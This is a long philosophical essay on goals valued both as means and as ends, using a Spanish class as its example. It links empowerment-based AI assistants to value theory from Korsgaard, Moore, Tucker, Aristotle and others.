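# Goals that are both means and ends, and whether a measure of options can classify them

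## Building up options, using them, and goals that do both

People pursue some goals for what they lead to, some for their own sake, and many for both reasons. Ruth, a hospital receptionist, takes a Spanish class on Tuesday evenings. She enjoys it, and it ends in a certificate that would qualify her for better-paid posts as an interpreter. Suppose an AI assistant helps Ruth manage her time and money, and keeps a rough account of when she is accumulating means (savings, skills, contacts) and when she is using them. The class looks like use, because she gives up the fee and her evenings for something she likes. It also looks like accumulation, because by next summer she will be able to apply for jobs that are out of her reach today. It is not obvious which category the class belongs in, or whether the assistant should keep two categories at all.

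An instrumental goal is one that a person pursues for what it leads to, as when Ruth saves for a deposit on a flat. A consummatory goal, such as dinner with her sister or a week by the sea, is one she pursues for its own sake, using means rather than building them up. The Spanish class is a dual goal, one she pursues both for itself and for what it leads to.

### Where the pair comes from

The word "consummatory" comes from the study of animal behaviour and is usually credited to Wallace Craig, an American zoologist who published an article on appetites and aversions in 1918. *The Evolution of Cognition* quotes Craig's definition, in which an appetite lasts as long as the stimulus the animal seeks is absent, and stops only after a consummatory action brings the animal to rest. If doves lack a proper nest, for example, they pace, call and keep foraging until they have enough material.

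The physiologist Charles Sherrington used "consummatory" in print in 1906, twelve years before Craig, for acts such as swallowing that end a series of movements, and he called the steps leading up to them "precurrent". *Medial Preoptic Regulation of the Ventral Tegmental Area*, an article on how the brain controls sexual behaviour, traces the two-part scheme to Sherrington but mistakenly credits Craig with coining "consummatory" as well as "appetitive". Craig's contribution was the account of appetite, the state that keeps an animal searching while the thing it needs is missing.

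Biologists still distinguish appetitive from consummatory behaviour. *Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, a review of a brain region involved in feeding, puts foraging, hunting and approaching food in the appetitive phase, and the acts that satisfy the need in the consummatory phase. *Wallace Craig's Appetites and Aversions as Constituents of Instincts* (2018), a centennial appreciation, finds that researchers cite Craig's article more now than in earlier decades. But Hinde (1953) had already concluded that appetitive behaviour and consummatory acts differ only in degree, since both show some spontaneity and both vary only within limits. *Medial Preoptic Regulation* concedes that exact boundaries can be hard to establish in sexual behaviour, but defends the distinction because changes to an animal's hormones or neurons affect the two kinds of behaviour differently.

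Sociologists adopted the word and changed its meaning. In the 1950s Talcott Parsons used "instrumental" and "consummatory" to classify the functions that any society must perform. Portes (1998), in *Social Capital*, a review of research on the benefits people get from their social ties, applies the two terms to people's motives for helping others. His instrumental helper expects something in return, at an unspecified date and perhaps in a different form, such as approval or loyalty. His consummatory helper gives alms or pays debts on time out of a sense of obligation. Few people enjoy paying debts, so a motive can be consummatory in this sense without pleasure, as long as the person does the thing for its own sake.

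There is a larger difference between Craig's doves and Ruth. In the biologists' scheme, the two terms name successive phases of one stretch of behaviour. The animal searches and then eats, so there is no need to ask whether a meal is also a search. Applied to human goals, the same terms name kinds of goal, and a person may pursue both kinds at the same time. Ruth, for example, enjoys herself and makes progress towards the certificate in the same two hours.

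### Assistants that raise a person's options

The pair matters to AI research because Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose that an assistant that does not know a person's goal should increase her ability to control her surroundings, so that she can more easily reach whatever goal she has. They point out that the more obvious method, inferring her goal from what she does and then working towards it, fails when she acts less rationally than the assistant's model assumes, or when her true goal is missing from the assistant's list of candidates. In their illustration, a robot operates four doors and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses her goal may open B, while one that tries to increase her options opens both B and C. Opening the other two would add no options, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

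Such a robot needs an option metric, a measure of how many different outcomes a person can bring about from a given situation. The best known is empowerment, which measures in bits how much the person's actions can determine later states.

Du and colleagues tried the idea on a simulated person walking across a grid. Some squares held blocks too heavy for her, and the assistant could move them. In one set of trials, four blocks hemmed her in at the centre. When an assistant that inferred her goal had only two candidates to consider, one of them the true goal, she always reached it, in 2.57 steps on average. When that assistant treated every square as a possible goal, she reached hers in only half the trials, because the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal itself. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence. With an assistant that worked to raise her options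 instead, she always arrived, but she took 4.8 steps. In a separate study, real people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an assistant trained on a simplified stand-in for empowerment. The assistant learned to steady the craft, which helped more landings succeed.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the method to more complicated settings, including a cooperative cooking game, and compares the assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions and flourish rather than fixing the best outcome in advance. This comparison favours the proposal because a child has most of her life to use what her parents help her acquire, whereas an adult of fifty has been acquiring things for decades and may reasonably want to use them.

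Critics in online discussions of the proposal worry about an assistant that would save and never spend. A crude count of options shows how this could happen. Suppose Ruth has $3,000 and would consider six ways to spend it, each costing the whole sum. She has six possible outcomes while she keeps the money, but only one after she pays for, say, a week by the sea. An assistant that always prefers the higher count will advise her to wait, and next month it will have the same reason to advise her to wait again.

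The slower walks on the grid are at most a mild sign of this problem. A badly placed block can stop the simulated person, but she moves toward her goal whenever her path is clear, and she has nothing to save up. The experiments show that increasing a person's options can help when she is stuck. Advising someone who already has means and could either keep or use them is a different problem.

### Reward, discounting and state value

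To state the worry precisely one needs a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that earn it a high score. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, full enough to settle what can happen next. An action is something the person or the assistant can do in that state, and it leads to another state. The reward of a state, r(s), is what the state is worth in itself at the moment someone reaches it. A discount factor, γ, usually a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: if γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it is one step away and as 8.1 when it is two steps away. State value, V(s), is the reward of a state plus the discounted reward expected after it:

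V(s) = r(s) + γV(s')

Here s' is the next state. If several states could follow, V(s') is the average of their values, weighted by probability. Since V(s') already includes the rewards of every state after s', the formula covers the whole future.

With invented numbers and γ = 0.9, here are the Spanish class and a tedious bookkeeping course that leads to a better job:

Spanish class: V = 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22

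Bookkeeping course: V = −5 + 0.9 × 30 = 22

The two states have the same value, so someone choosing by V alone would be indifferent between them, but that value comes from very different sources. If both jobs disappeared and neither course led to anything else of value, the Spanish class would still be worth 4, and Ruth would be better off dropping bookkeeping.

The formula divides a state's value into the immediate reward, r(s), and the discounted value of what follows, γV(s'). This is close to dividing a goal's worth into its worth as an end and its worth as a means, but the two divisions can differ. Suppose the Spanish class runs for two terms, each with a reward of 4, before the job worth 20. At the start of the first term, the state value is 4 + 0.9 × 22 = 23.8. Of this, 19.8 lies in the future, and 3.6 of that future amount is Ruth's enjoyment of the second term. That enjoyment is as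 much an end as her enjoyment of the first term, but the formula includes it in γV(s') because it comes later.

The assistant has its own reward, separate from Ruth's. Du and colleagues build it from general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, plus the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight. It doesn't include what the states are worth to the person. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, under certain conditions, an assistant that maximizes a version of empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward. The proof assumes a long enough horizon, a world in which every state is reachable, and people who tend to choose what rewards them. It also assumes that the possible rewards are spread evenly over the states, so that before the assistant learns anything about a person, each state is equally likely to be the one she wants. Because the guarantee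 is about an average over many possible people, it doesn't establish how well the assistant would serve a particular receptionist who likes Spanish.

### The challenge, step by step

Ruth's class makes trouble for the critics and for the proposal they criticize. The argument runs as follows.

1. The worry that an assistant would save and never spend sorts human goals into two classes: instrumental goals, which call for building up means, and consummatory goals, which call for using them.
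2. Many important goals, among them education, work and friendship, fall in both classes.
3. An option metric registers what a person can bring about, and has no means of sorting her goals.
4. So the metric cannot settle when an assistant should help a person build up her options and when it should help her use them.

Premises 1 and 2 count against the critics, who seem to have described the assistant's failing in terms that don't fit much of what people care about. They could reply that the two classes only need to alternate, as in AI researcher Richard Ngo's picture of a growing phase followed by a spending phase. That reply fits the deposit on the flat better than Tuesday evenings.

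Premise 3 counts against the metric, and it is plausible for any measure based only on which states a person can reach. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a version of empowerment that is a partial exception. It measures the influence of what a person tends to do rather than of the best she could do, and her habits partly reflect her wishes. But a record of Ruth turning up every week would look much the same whether she came for the company, to learn the subjunctive, or for the certificate.

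The step to 4 needs a further premise, that an assistant must sort goals before it can time its help well, and the two courses above give some reason to doubt this. Someone who knew that both courses were worth 22 could choose between them and a third worth 25 without asking how much of any total came from enjoyment. In that case, the option metric falls short because it doesn't give the totals, which is a more basic problem than lacking a way to sort goals.

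Premise 2 refutes the sorting claim, which says that every goal is either instrumental or consummatory, but not both. A single dual goal is enough to make that false. A defender might split Ruth's goal into a consummatory goal of enjoying her Tuesdays and an instrumental goal of getting the certificate. But there is only one class to enrol in, and the assistant has to decide whether to leave room for it in the calendar. Saying that the class serves each goal to some degree replaces sorting with measurement.

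Measuring introduces a weaker claim, the two-value claim. On this claim, every goal has some amount of final value (its value as an end) and some amount of instrumental value (its value because of what it brings about), and one can tell the two apart. Either amount may be zero. Dual goals fit this claim, since they are the goals for which both amounts are above zero. Hinde's finding about animals would fit it too, because the claim leads one to expect differences of degree.

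The last clause is the most open to challenge. Suppose Ruth enjoys the class partly because it is helping her toward a job as a hospital interpreter, and her enjoyment would fall from 4 to 1 if the hospital abolished its interpreting posts. The 3 points she would lose are real enjoyment that she has in the classroom, so they seem to belong to the class's value as an end. But they depend on the job, so one could also argue for counting them toward its value as a means.

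## Korsgaard's distinction between final value and intrinsic value

Ruth would lose three points of enjoyment along with the interpreting job, which raises the questions of whether she values the class as an end and what the value of the class depends on. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard argued that philosophers often treat these as one question and so mistake ends for means.

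In a passage that *Distinguished Distinctions* (Pakaluk, 2007) reproduces, Korsgaard argues that "intrinsic" and "instrumental" value, which philosophers commonly treat as opposites, belong to different pairs. "Instrumental" describes a way of valuing something. People value money, tools and chores for the sake of something else. The opposite is to value a thing for its own sake, as an end, and philosophers call such an end a "final" good. "Intrinsic" describes where a thing's goodness comes from. An intrinsically good thing has its goodness in itself, while an extrinsically good thing gets it from another source.

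People who confuse the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction with the final/instrumental one make bad arguments about pleasant things. Suppose the Spanish class is good only because Ruth enjoys it. Its value is then extrinsic, because it depends on something besides the class. Anyone who takes "extrinsic" to mean "instrumental" will conclude that the class is a mere means to pleasure, like a pill that would produce the same pleasure. Korsgaard rejects that inference. Ruth can care about the class for its own sake even if she would stop caring about it once it bored her.

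Combining the two pairs gives four possibilities:

| | The thing has its value in itself (intrinsic) | The thing gets its value from another source (extrinsic) |
|---|---|---|
| People value it as an end | A person whom a friend loves for herself | A mink coat that its owner would not swap for a warmer parka (disputed) |
| People value it as a means | A person whom a schemer treats as a tool (disputed) | Money, for most people |

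The example of the schemer comes from Rae Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value*. He fits the table because its rows describe what people do, and he treats his victim as a tool even though she has value in herself. If the rows instead described the value a thing has regardless of what anyone thinks of it, his cell would need something whose usefulness was intrinsic. Many philosophers doubt that any such thing exists, because usefulness seems to depend on effects. The mink coat is disputed because critics deny that a thing can be good as an end while owing its goodness to something else.

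The same thing can also appear in both rows. Ruth, for example, values her class both as an end and as a means.

An anonymous commenter on Pakaluk's post found it odd that Korsgaard defines "final" and "instrumental" by how people value things, but "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" by the value things have. People can value a thing wrongly, so Langton draws both distinctions twice, once for ways of having value and once for ways of valuing. Penicillin, for example, had instrumental value for millennia before anyone knew what it could do, and a miser loves money for its own sake even though it is only a means. Langton also describes Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. He values the ring neither as an end nor for its effects, so valuing a thing for the sake of something else is broader than valuing it as a means.

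### The mink coat

The mink coat is the best-known example in the 1983 paper. Miles Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* quotes Korsgaard's observation that people who want mink coats want them for more than warmth, because they will not exchange them for plastic parkas that protect them better. This applies the substitution test, which asks whether a person would swap a thing for another that produces the same results better. Someone might put the coat on a list of things he has always wanted, next to travel or peace of mind. So he values it at least partly as an end.

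But a coat is also essentially an instrument. If people did not feel the cold, nobody would want coats or even think of them. The value of this one depends on human physiology, on the economy, and on what mink symbolizes to the people who see it. Korsgaard calls it absurd to say that such a coat is valuable in itself.

The owner's refusal to swap shows that he wants something from the coat besides warmth, but this could be another result, such as his neighbours' envy. An owner who wanted their envy would trade the mink for anything they envied more. The example works only for an owner who would refuse even that trade, though such an owner is easy to imagine.

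In such cases, Korsgaard says, people value luxurious instruments for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness". Handsome china and enamelled frying pans are further examples. Guy Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, stresses that usefulness is only one such condition. People might value other kinds of object for their own sakes on the condition that they are rare, are historically important, or once belonged to a particular person.

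A later paper, *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (Korsgaard, 1986), applies the idea to activities. Korsgaard writes that some ends are also means, and that their usefulness makes it possible to choose them as ends. Taking a walk is both useful and pleasant, and in her view people find it pleasant because they need exercise. Ruth's three points fit this description. She enjoys those hours more because they help her make progress.

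### Moore's lone objects and Kant's good will

The English philosopher G. E. Moore would not have accepted the coat as an end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), Moore tested whether a thing is good in itself by imagining it existing in absolute isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. He used this test against hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself. They must say that a world of pure pleasure, with no knowledge, love or enjoyment of beauty, is better than a world with all three and slightly less pleasure, a conclusion Moore thought absurd.

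A mink coat alone in an empty universe is no good to anyone, so it fails the test for intrinsic value. This test is stricter than asking whether a person would still want a thing that led to nothing further, because it also removes the person, the cold weather and the history of fur. The test may also pass things that lack intrinsic value. Langton points out that a lone object is rare, but she doubts that rarity gives anything value in itself.

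Part of the disagreement is about what "intrinsic" means. Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) contrasts Moore's strict view with a looser one, on which a state's intrinsic goodness is the share of the world's goodness located in it, whatever that share depends on. In the looser sense, a thing can be intrinsically good even if its goodness depends on cold weather. If the word is used in Moore's sense, the substantive question is whether an end's goodness can depend on anything outside it.

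Moore held that an end is good whether or not anyone takes an interest in it. Korsgaard prefers the view she finds in Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, that people's interest in a thing can make it good as an end. For Kant, the only unconditionally good thing is a good will, the will of a person who chooses rationally and morally. Everybody wants happiness for its own sake, but it is good only when the happy person has a good will. Happiness is therefore, like the coat, an end whose goodness depends on a condition.

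Korsgaard reconstructs the reasoning as a regress. A means is good if its end is good. If the end is good only under some condition, one must ask about that condition, and the regress can stop only at something unconditionally good. On her reading, this unconditional good is the power of rational choice, which gives value to whatever it chooses. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen object in *A Distinction in Value* (1999) that the condition of a thing's goodness does not have to be good itself. Langton makes a similar point about sources of value, remarking that chicken manure can produce good roses.

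Korsgaard later changed her mind about part of this. In her early papers, she wrote as though human beings simply have unconditional value and pass some of it on to the things they choose. In a 1998 reply to a critic, quoted by Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, she says that people also confer value on themselves, and concedes that those papers made value sound like a substance transferred by choice. In *Natural History of the Good Selections*, a manuscript sent to a New York University colloquium, Korsgaard (2025) moves even further from Moore, arguing that everything good must be good for someone, and that its being good for someone explains why it is good at all.

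Langton opposes both the early and the revised versions. Korsgaard holds that happiness is good because people value it, rather than that people value it because it is good, and Langton thinks this makes goodness subjective. Her test case is Maria von Herbert, a reader of Kant's who wrote to him in 1791, grieving over the end of a love affair. Maria wrote again in 1793 that she felt a vast emptiness and that nothing attracted her. Langton objects that it would surely still be good for Maria to be happy, although she no longer cares about happiness. The revised version does worse, because it implies that a person who has stopped valuing herself has no value. Langton thinks Kant would have rejected this, and that he made the value of happiness conditional on people deserving it, not on their choosing it.

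Her criticism also separates conditional value from extrinsic value, which Korsgaard treats as equivalent. If Maria did confer value on herself, that value would be conditional, because it would depend on her own act of valuing. It would still be intrinsic, because she could perform that act even if she were alone in the universe.

Langton disagrees with Korsgaard about where value comes from, but she still calls Korsgaard's two distinctions "immensely helpful", with some amendments of her own. One can tell ends from means, and intrinsic from extrinsic value, without settling whether human choice creates value.

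### Lincoln's pen and Princess Diana's dress

Using people's interests to show that an end can have extrinsic value raises a further problem. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that "the source of a thing's value" may mean either the features that make it good or whatever gives those features their importance. They compare this to chess, where the position on the board makes a move legal, but only because people have agreed on the rules. Similarly, Ruth's interest might make the class valuable even though everything that interests her, the talk and the jokes and the grammar, takes place inside the class. Moore could then call the value intrinsic. To prove him wrong, one needs an end that people value for its relation to something outside it.

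Shelly Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen served its purpose long ago, but Kagan suggests, in a passage that Tucker quotes, that people could now reasonably value it for its own sake and that the world would be poorer without it. The pen would probably not have this value without its history as an instrument. Kagan presents this only as a possibility, but if he is right, a thing can be good as an end because it was once good as a means.

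Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value just because it was hers. They consider the objection that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to her. They answer that the wish for a connection may explain how people came to care about the dress without being what they care about. They compare the dress to an untouched wilderness, which keeps its value for people who could never visit it.

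Another objection is that the valuable item is the fact that the dress exists, rather than the dress itself. This fact includes the dress's connection with Diana, so the fact's value would be intrinsic after all. They reply that this gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, for example, that is because the wilderness itself is good.

### Tucker's objection

Tucker argues that none of these objects can have final value. For the pen, the argument goes as follows.

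1. A thing has final value only if it does not have that value because something else has value.
2. If the pen has final value, it has it because of its instrumental value.
3. The pen has instrumental value because something else has value, namely the good it helped to bring about.
4. "Because of" is transitive: if A holds because of B, and B because of C, then A holds because of C.
5. So if the pen has final value, it has it because something else has value, which premise 1 rules out.

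The same reasoning applies to the coat, since Korsgaard herself calls it essentially instrumental. The dress needs an extra step, because nobody claims that it is good because it is useful. Tucker asks the reader to imagine that Diana had been a villain. The dress would then have had a different value, so its actual value depends on the value of her life and deeds.

He reaches the same result from two other accounts of final value. One requires anything with final value to merit concern for its own sake, and the other requires it to contribute directly to the world's value. But the pen merits concern because what it achieved does, and it contributes to the world's value through that achievement. He thinks the pen, dress and coat have sentimental value, the power to stir someone's feelings, which is neither final nor instrumental value. Sentimental value is always value for a particular person,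 whereas he takes final value to be impartial. Anyone who agrees with Korsgaard's 2025 manuscript will reject that contrast, because she holds that all value is value for someone.

A defender of the examples could try to weaken premise 1 so that a thing can have final value as long as it does not have its value *only* because something else does. Tucker answers that almost everything would then qualify. A knife is valuable as a means partly because the outcomes it serves are valuable, but also because of its shape and the laws of nature. Its value would therefore count as non-derivative, although it is clearly value as a means.

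This shows that the word "only" is wrong, but the premise can also be weakened in a narrower way. One thing's value may be the source of another's, or only a condition for it. Langton reports the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's example that some jokes are funny only when the person they mock is in the room, though that person is not the source of the humour. Similarly, if the winter turns colder and keeping warm matters more, a parka's value as protection rises because it derives from the value of warmth. The owner's delight in a beautifully made coat need not rise, even if he would never have cared about coats in a world where nobody minded the cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difference. If A is a means to B, the value A has for that reason may merely reflect B's value, or A may have it in its own right.

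The knife still counts as derivative on this test, because its worth rises and falls with the worth of what it can do. The pen probably does too, since people would treasure it less if the Proclamation had done half as much good. Similarly, they would treasure the dress less if they thought less of Diana. Langton reaches a similar verdict for a different reason. She thinks people value the pen and the dress for the sake of something else, as Rudolph values his ring. The coat has a stronger claim to non-derivative value than the pen or the dress. It is also the closest of the three to Ruth's class, because it is still useful while its owner enjoys it.

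Another of Tucker's arguments applies more directly to goals. In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Tucker writes that an end is something a person can aim to bring about, and that nobody can bring about a coat or a person in that sense. One can only aim at a state of affairs, such as owning the coat. Suppose the friendship between Linus and Sally is good only if it makes them happy. Tucker would place the final value in the wider state, their happy friendship, which already includes the condition. Counting both the friendship and the happy friendship as good would count the same value twice.

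### Can usefulness be intrinsic?

Dale Dorsey (2012), in *Can instrumental value be intrinsic?*, also challenges Moore's view, by arguing that instrumental value can be intrinsic. Most philosophers class it as extrinsic because it depends on a thing's effects. Dorsey instead analyses it as a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely in a cupboard, and its fragility seems to belong to the glass itself. If a knife's usefulness is like that, then its instrumental value is intrinsic in some circumstances.

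Moore identifies value as an end with intrinsic value. If some instrumental value is also intrinsic, he can no longer tell value as an end from value as a means. This supports Korsgaard's separation of the final/instrumental distinction from the intrinsic/extrinsic one without relying on the examples of coats, pens or dresses. It also provides a case of the disputed combination, something valued as a means whose value is intrinsic.

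Whether it succeeds depends on what instrumental value is. The commenter on Pakaluk's post defines instrumental value by a thing's actual causal relations, so a knife nobody ever uses has none. Langton counts instrumental value as extrinsic, but she allows that penicillin would have it even in a world where nobody ever noticed the mould. Penicillin in that world never has any effects to get its value from, so her example fits Dorsey's account better than her own.

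### Where this leaves dual goals

The idea that one thing can be good both for its own sake and for its results is very old. Korsgaard cites Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates puts justice among the things that a happy person must love in both ways. Followers of Moore can agree. On the usual Moorean definitions, the same commenter on Pakaluk's post notes, a thing may have both intrinsic and instrumental goodness. Tucker denies that the coat has final value but still says that things with final value often have instrumental value as well. No side of this debate therefore supports the sorting claim.

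Korsgaard's scheme also allows a closer connection, in which a goal is worth having as an end partly because it is useful. If the hospital abolished its interpreting posts, Ruth would lose the prospect of the job and 3 of her 4 points of enjoyment. On Korsgaard's account, all 4 points are final value, but 3 of them depend on the job prospect. Tucker can accept that total, because he treats pleasure as a standard example of something good as an end. The job prospect causes Ruth's extra pleasure, but it need not be what makes that pleasure good.

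So the 3 points are part of the class's value as an end, and counting them toward its value as a means too would count them twice. The claim that the class has two values still holds, because its final value can be distinguished from its instrumental value even if both fall together for the same reason.

A goal's value as a means and its value as an end may not add up to everything it is worth, however. Suppose Ruth also keeps going to class because her grandmother spoke Spanish. Like Rudolph with his ring, she then values the class for the sake of something else, but not for its effects. The two-value claim can allow for this, but subtracting the class's worth as a means from its total worth to Ruth would not tell us how much she values it as an end.

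## Different ways in which a goal can be both a means and an end

Ruth might like her lessons and separately want the interpreting job. Her liking might instead depend on the job, or have developed because she wanted it. In each case the lessons are both a means and an end, but the two-value claim also requires that we can tell the two values apart. Whether we can depends on the kind of dual goal. There are at least five kinds, and two thought experiments help to distinguish them.

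### The removal test and the substitution test

The removal test is whether a person would still want a thing if it led to nothing further. If Ruth would still go to the Tuesday class after learning that no employer accepted the certificate, she wants the class at least partly as an end. The idea goes back to Aristotle. According to the philosopher Henry Richardson (1992), Aristotle holds that people choose a thing for its own sake only if they would be glad to have it even when no advantage resulted. The "only if" makes the test very strict, because anything that fails it must be a mere means.

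The substitution test, which Korsgaard applied to the mink coat, checks whether a person would swap a thing for an alternative that produces the same results better. Her refusal doesn't show that she wants the thing as an end unless the alternative produces all the same results, including any that she might not admit to.

The rival should also be only slightly better as a means. Suppose Ruth's enjoyment of her Spanish class is worth 4 and the job prospect, after discounting, is worth 18. The class is then worth 22 to her, so she would turn down a dull course whose prospects were worth 19 but accept one whose prospects were worth 23, even though she likes Spanish just as much. Accepting a swap is therefore evidence of a mere means only when the gain is small.

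Each test also gives a number. If the job disappears, the class is worth 4 to her. She will take a dull alternative only if its job prospects are worth at least 4 more to her than those of the class. The two numbers agree here because her enjoyment does not depend on the job.

### Two values side by side

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon gets Socrates to agree that there are three classes of goods. People want some goods, such as harmless pleasures, only for their own sake. They want others, such as knowledge, sight and health, both for their own sake and for their results. Exercise, medical care and money-making are disagreeable, and people accept them only for the rewards. Socrates puts justice in the second class, which he calls the highest.

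Glaucon answers that most people would put justice with medical care. To find out who is right, he proposes an extreme version of the removal test. He compares a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust, and who is whipped, tortured and finally killed, with an unjust man whom everyone believes to be just. Socrates has to show that the just man is still happier. This is more than he needs to show that justice is good for its own sake, because Glaucon has added torture as well as taking away the rewards. A person could value justice as an end and still doubt that it outweighs torture.

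Health is an easier case. If a friend asks why exercise is good, one can answer that it promotes health. The friend may then ask why health is good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two possible answers. One can name a further good that explains its value, or say that being healthy just is a good way to be. Both answers are true of the goods that Plato puts in the middle class.

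Aristotle makes a similar remark in Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He writes that people choose honour, pleasure, understanding and every virtue for their own sake, since they would choose each of them even if nothing came of it. But people also choose them for the sake of happiness, expecting to become happy by means of them. On the simplest reading, each of these things has two separate values. A surgeon may enjoy her colleagues' respect and also get the more interesting operations because of it. If the hospital began to assign operations by lottery, she would lose the second benefit and keep the first. We can add values like these, just as we can add Ruth's 4 and 18.

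### Constitutive means

Aristotle's remark could also mean that pleasure and virtue are parts of happiness rather than causes of it. He opens the *Ethics* by distinguishing ends that are activities from ends that are products, such as the vessel a shipbuilder makes. When there is a product, he thinks it is better than the work that produces it.

J. L. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, argues that happiness is not a product in this sense. The Greek word *eudaimonia* means something like the best possible life, and Ackrill calls it "a life, not the reward of a life". In his golf example, a player buys a club in order to play golf, and has finished buying it before the game starts. He also putts for the sake of the game, but putting is itself part of playing golf. A round of golf can in turn be part of a good holiday.

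A constitutive means serves an end by being part of it. Ackrill concludes that an activity can be an end in itself and also be done for the sake of *eudaimonia*, because *eudaimonia* consists of activities that are ends in themselves. Nobody seeks *eudaimonia* for the sake of anything else, since it includes every other final end.

This reading has some support in Aristotle's Greek. The phrase usually translated as "means" denotes "things toward the end", as the essay *Means and Ends* points out, and such things can be components of the end as well as tools for reaching it. W. F. R. Hardie had earlier described such an "inclusive end" in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*. Anyone can see that pursuing one object too ardently may mean losing others they value, and someone who takes this into account is, at least sometimes, planning a whole life. But in the last book of the *Nicomachean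 Ethics* Aristotle ranks contemplation highest, and many scholars conclude that happiness strictly consists in contemplation alone. They need some other account of how courage or honour could be for the sake of happiness.

Both tests work badly when the means is part of the end. Richardson illustrates the removal test by saying that people would exercise virtue even if happiness did not result. A reader's note on that passage objects that happiness is not a gain in the way wealth is, and that virtue is a constituent of it. Putting is similarly part of golf, and it is hard to say what putting without golf would be. So "nothing further" is ambiguous. A golfer would still want to putt if only later effects, such as a trophy, were removed, but if the round were removed too, he would just be knocking a ball into a hole on an empty green, which may not interest him.

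The substitution test has a different fault. Putting is part of a full round of golf, so no substitute for it could give a golfer the full round. Even a golfer who loathes putting, and putts only for the sake of the round, would have to refuse every swap. His refusal is therefore no evidence that he values putting as an end. It also follows that a constitutive means is a dual goal only if the person values the part for itself too.

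Adding the value of a part to the value of the whole counts the part twice. Suppose a round of golf is worth 10 to a golfer, a round without putting is worth 2, and an hour of putting on its own is worth 1. The 10 already includes the putting. There is also no obvious way to divide the 10 between the putting and the rest of the round. Removing the putting lowers the value by 8, but putting on its own is worth only 1, and the other 7 comes from combining it with the rest. Moore held as a general principle that a whole need not be worth the sum of its parts.

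A defender of the two-value claim could reply that none of the 10 is instrumental value, because putting does not cause the round. The reply is correct under the definition of instrumental value, and it keeps the claim true of the round as a whole. But it does not settle how much of the final value belongs to the putting.

### Ends whose value depends on usefulness

Korsgaard's mink coat is an example of this kind, and so is the version of Ruth who would lose 3 of her 4 points of enjoyment if the hospital abolished its interpreting posts. The two tests give different figures for her. Without the job, the class is worth only 1 point. But as long as the job is still possible, she enjoys her evenings fully, so a dull alternative would need job prospects worth 4 points more than the class's.

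The substitution test gives the better figure, since all 4 points are enjoyment she has in the classroom. The removal test would assign 1 point to the class as an end and the other 21 to the class as a means, which overstates its value as a means by 3. If her enjoyment depended wholly on the job, the class would fail the removal test. On the strict condition that Richardson finds in Aristotle, it would then be a mere means, however much she enjoyed it. Korsgaard's examples are a reason to reject that condition. One can still add the two values as separate amounts, provided one measures the enjoyment while the job is on offer.

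Aristotle's account of courage also poses a problem for the condition. *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics* (Hirji, 2018) starts from the puzzle that Aristotle treats virtuous actions as parts of happiness, which makes them ends, but also holds that they aim at something beyond themselves. Nobody would choose to go into battle, or give away much of her wealth, if no good came of it.

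Hirji accepts that virtuous actions, like health, are valuable both as means and as ends, but thinks this needs an explanation, because aiming at certain results is part of what makes these actions virtuous. A soldier's action is brave partly because it aims to protect the city, and a gift is generous partly because it aims to benefit others. Hirji distinguishes a virtuous action, which is done for the sake of its result, from "acting virtuously", which means performing the action as an exercise of one's good character. Acting virtuously is an end, but a person can do it only by performing actions that aim at such results.

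The tests support this division. A soldier of good character would not want a battle that protected nobody, and he would gladly exchange a battle that protected the city for a treaty that protected it a little better. By both tests the battle is a means. Acting well is different, since he can do that while negotiating the treaty or in a defence that fails. His bravery depends on his aiming at the city's safety, but he may value having acted bravely even if the city falls.

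### Benefits that come only to people who do not seek them

In these cases a thing's value as an end depends on its usefulness, but the reverse is also possible. Jon Elster's *States that are essentially by-products* discusses psychological and social states that can come about only as by-products of actions taken for other ends. Trying to produce such a state prevents it, but people are tempted to try because some of these states are very useful or desirable.

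Forgetting one's worries is a plausible example. Suppose the verbs in Ruth's Tuesday Spanish class take all her attention, so she stops thinking about the hospital for two hours, and this relief is worth 2 to her. If she went to class to forget the hospital, she would keep checking whether she had forgotten it, and each check would remind her of it.

Elster's definition requires only that Ruth have some aim other than relief, so it does not by itself make the class an end. Working hard for the certificate might clear her head just as well. The class has to be an end only if she can't get the relief without real interest in the class.

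John Stuart Mill makes a claim of this stronger sort about virtue in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He holds that actions count as virtuous because they promote happiness, but that a mind is not in the state most conducive to the general happiness unless it loves virtue for itself, even when virtue fails to produce its usual benefits. For example, a shopkeeper who is honest only when honesty benefits him has to work out each time whether it does, and his customers cannot rely on him to be honest.

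Generosity may be similar. Hirji notes that if a person gives money away because giving is part of her own happiness, her motive looks objectionably egoistic. A gift made for that reason may not be generous at all, and then it would not add to her happiness in the way she hoped.

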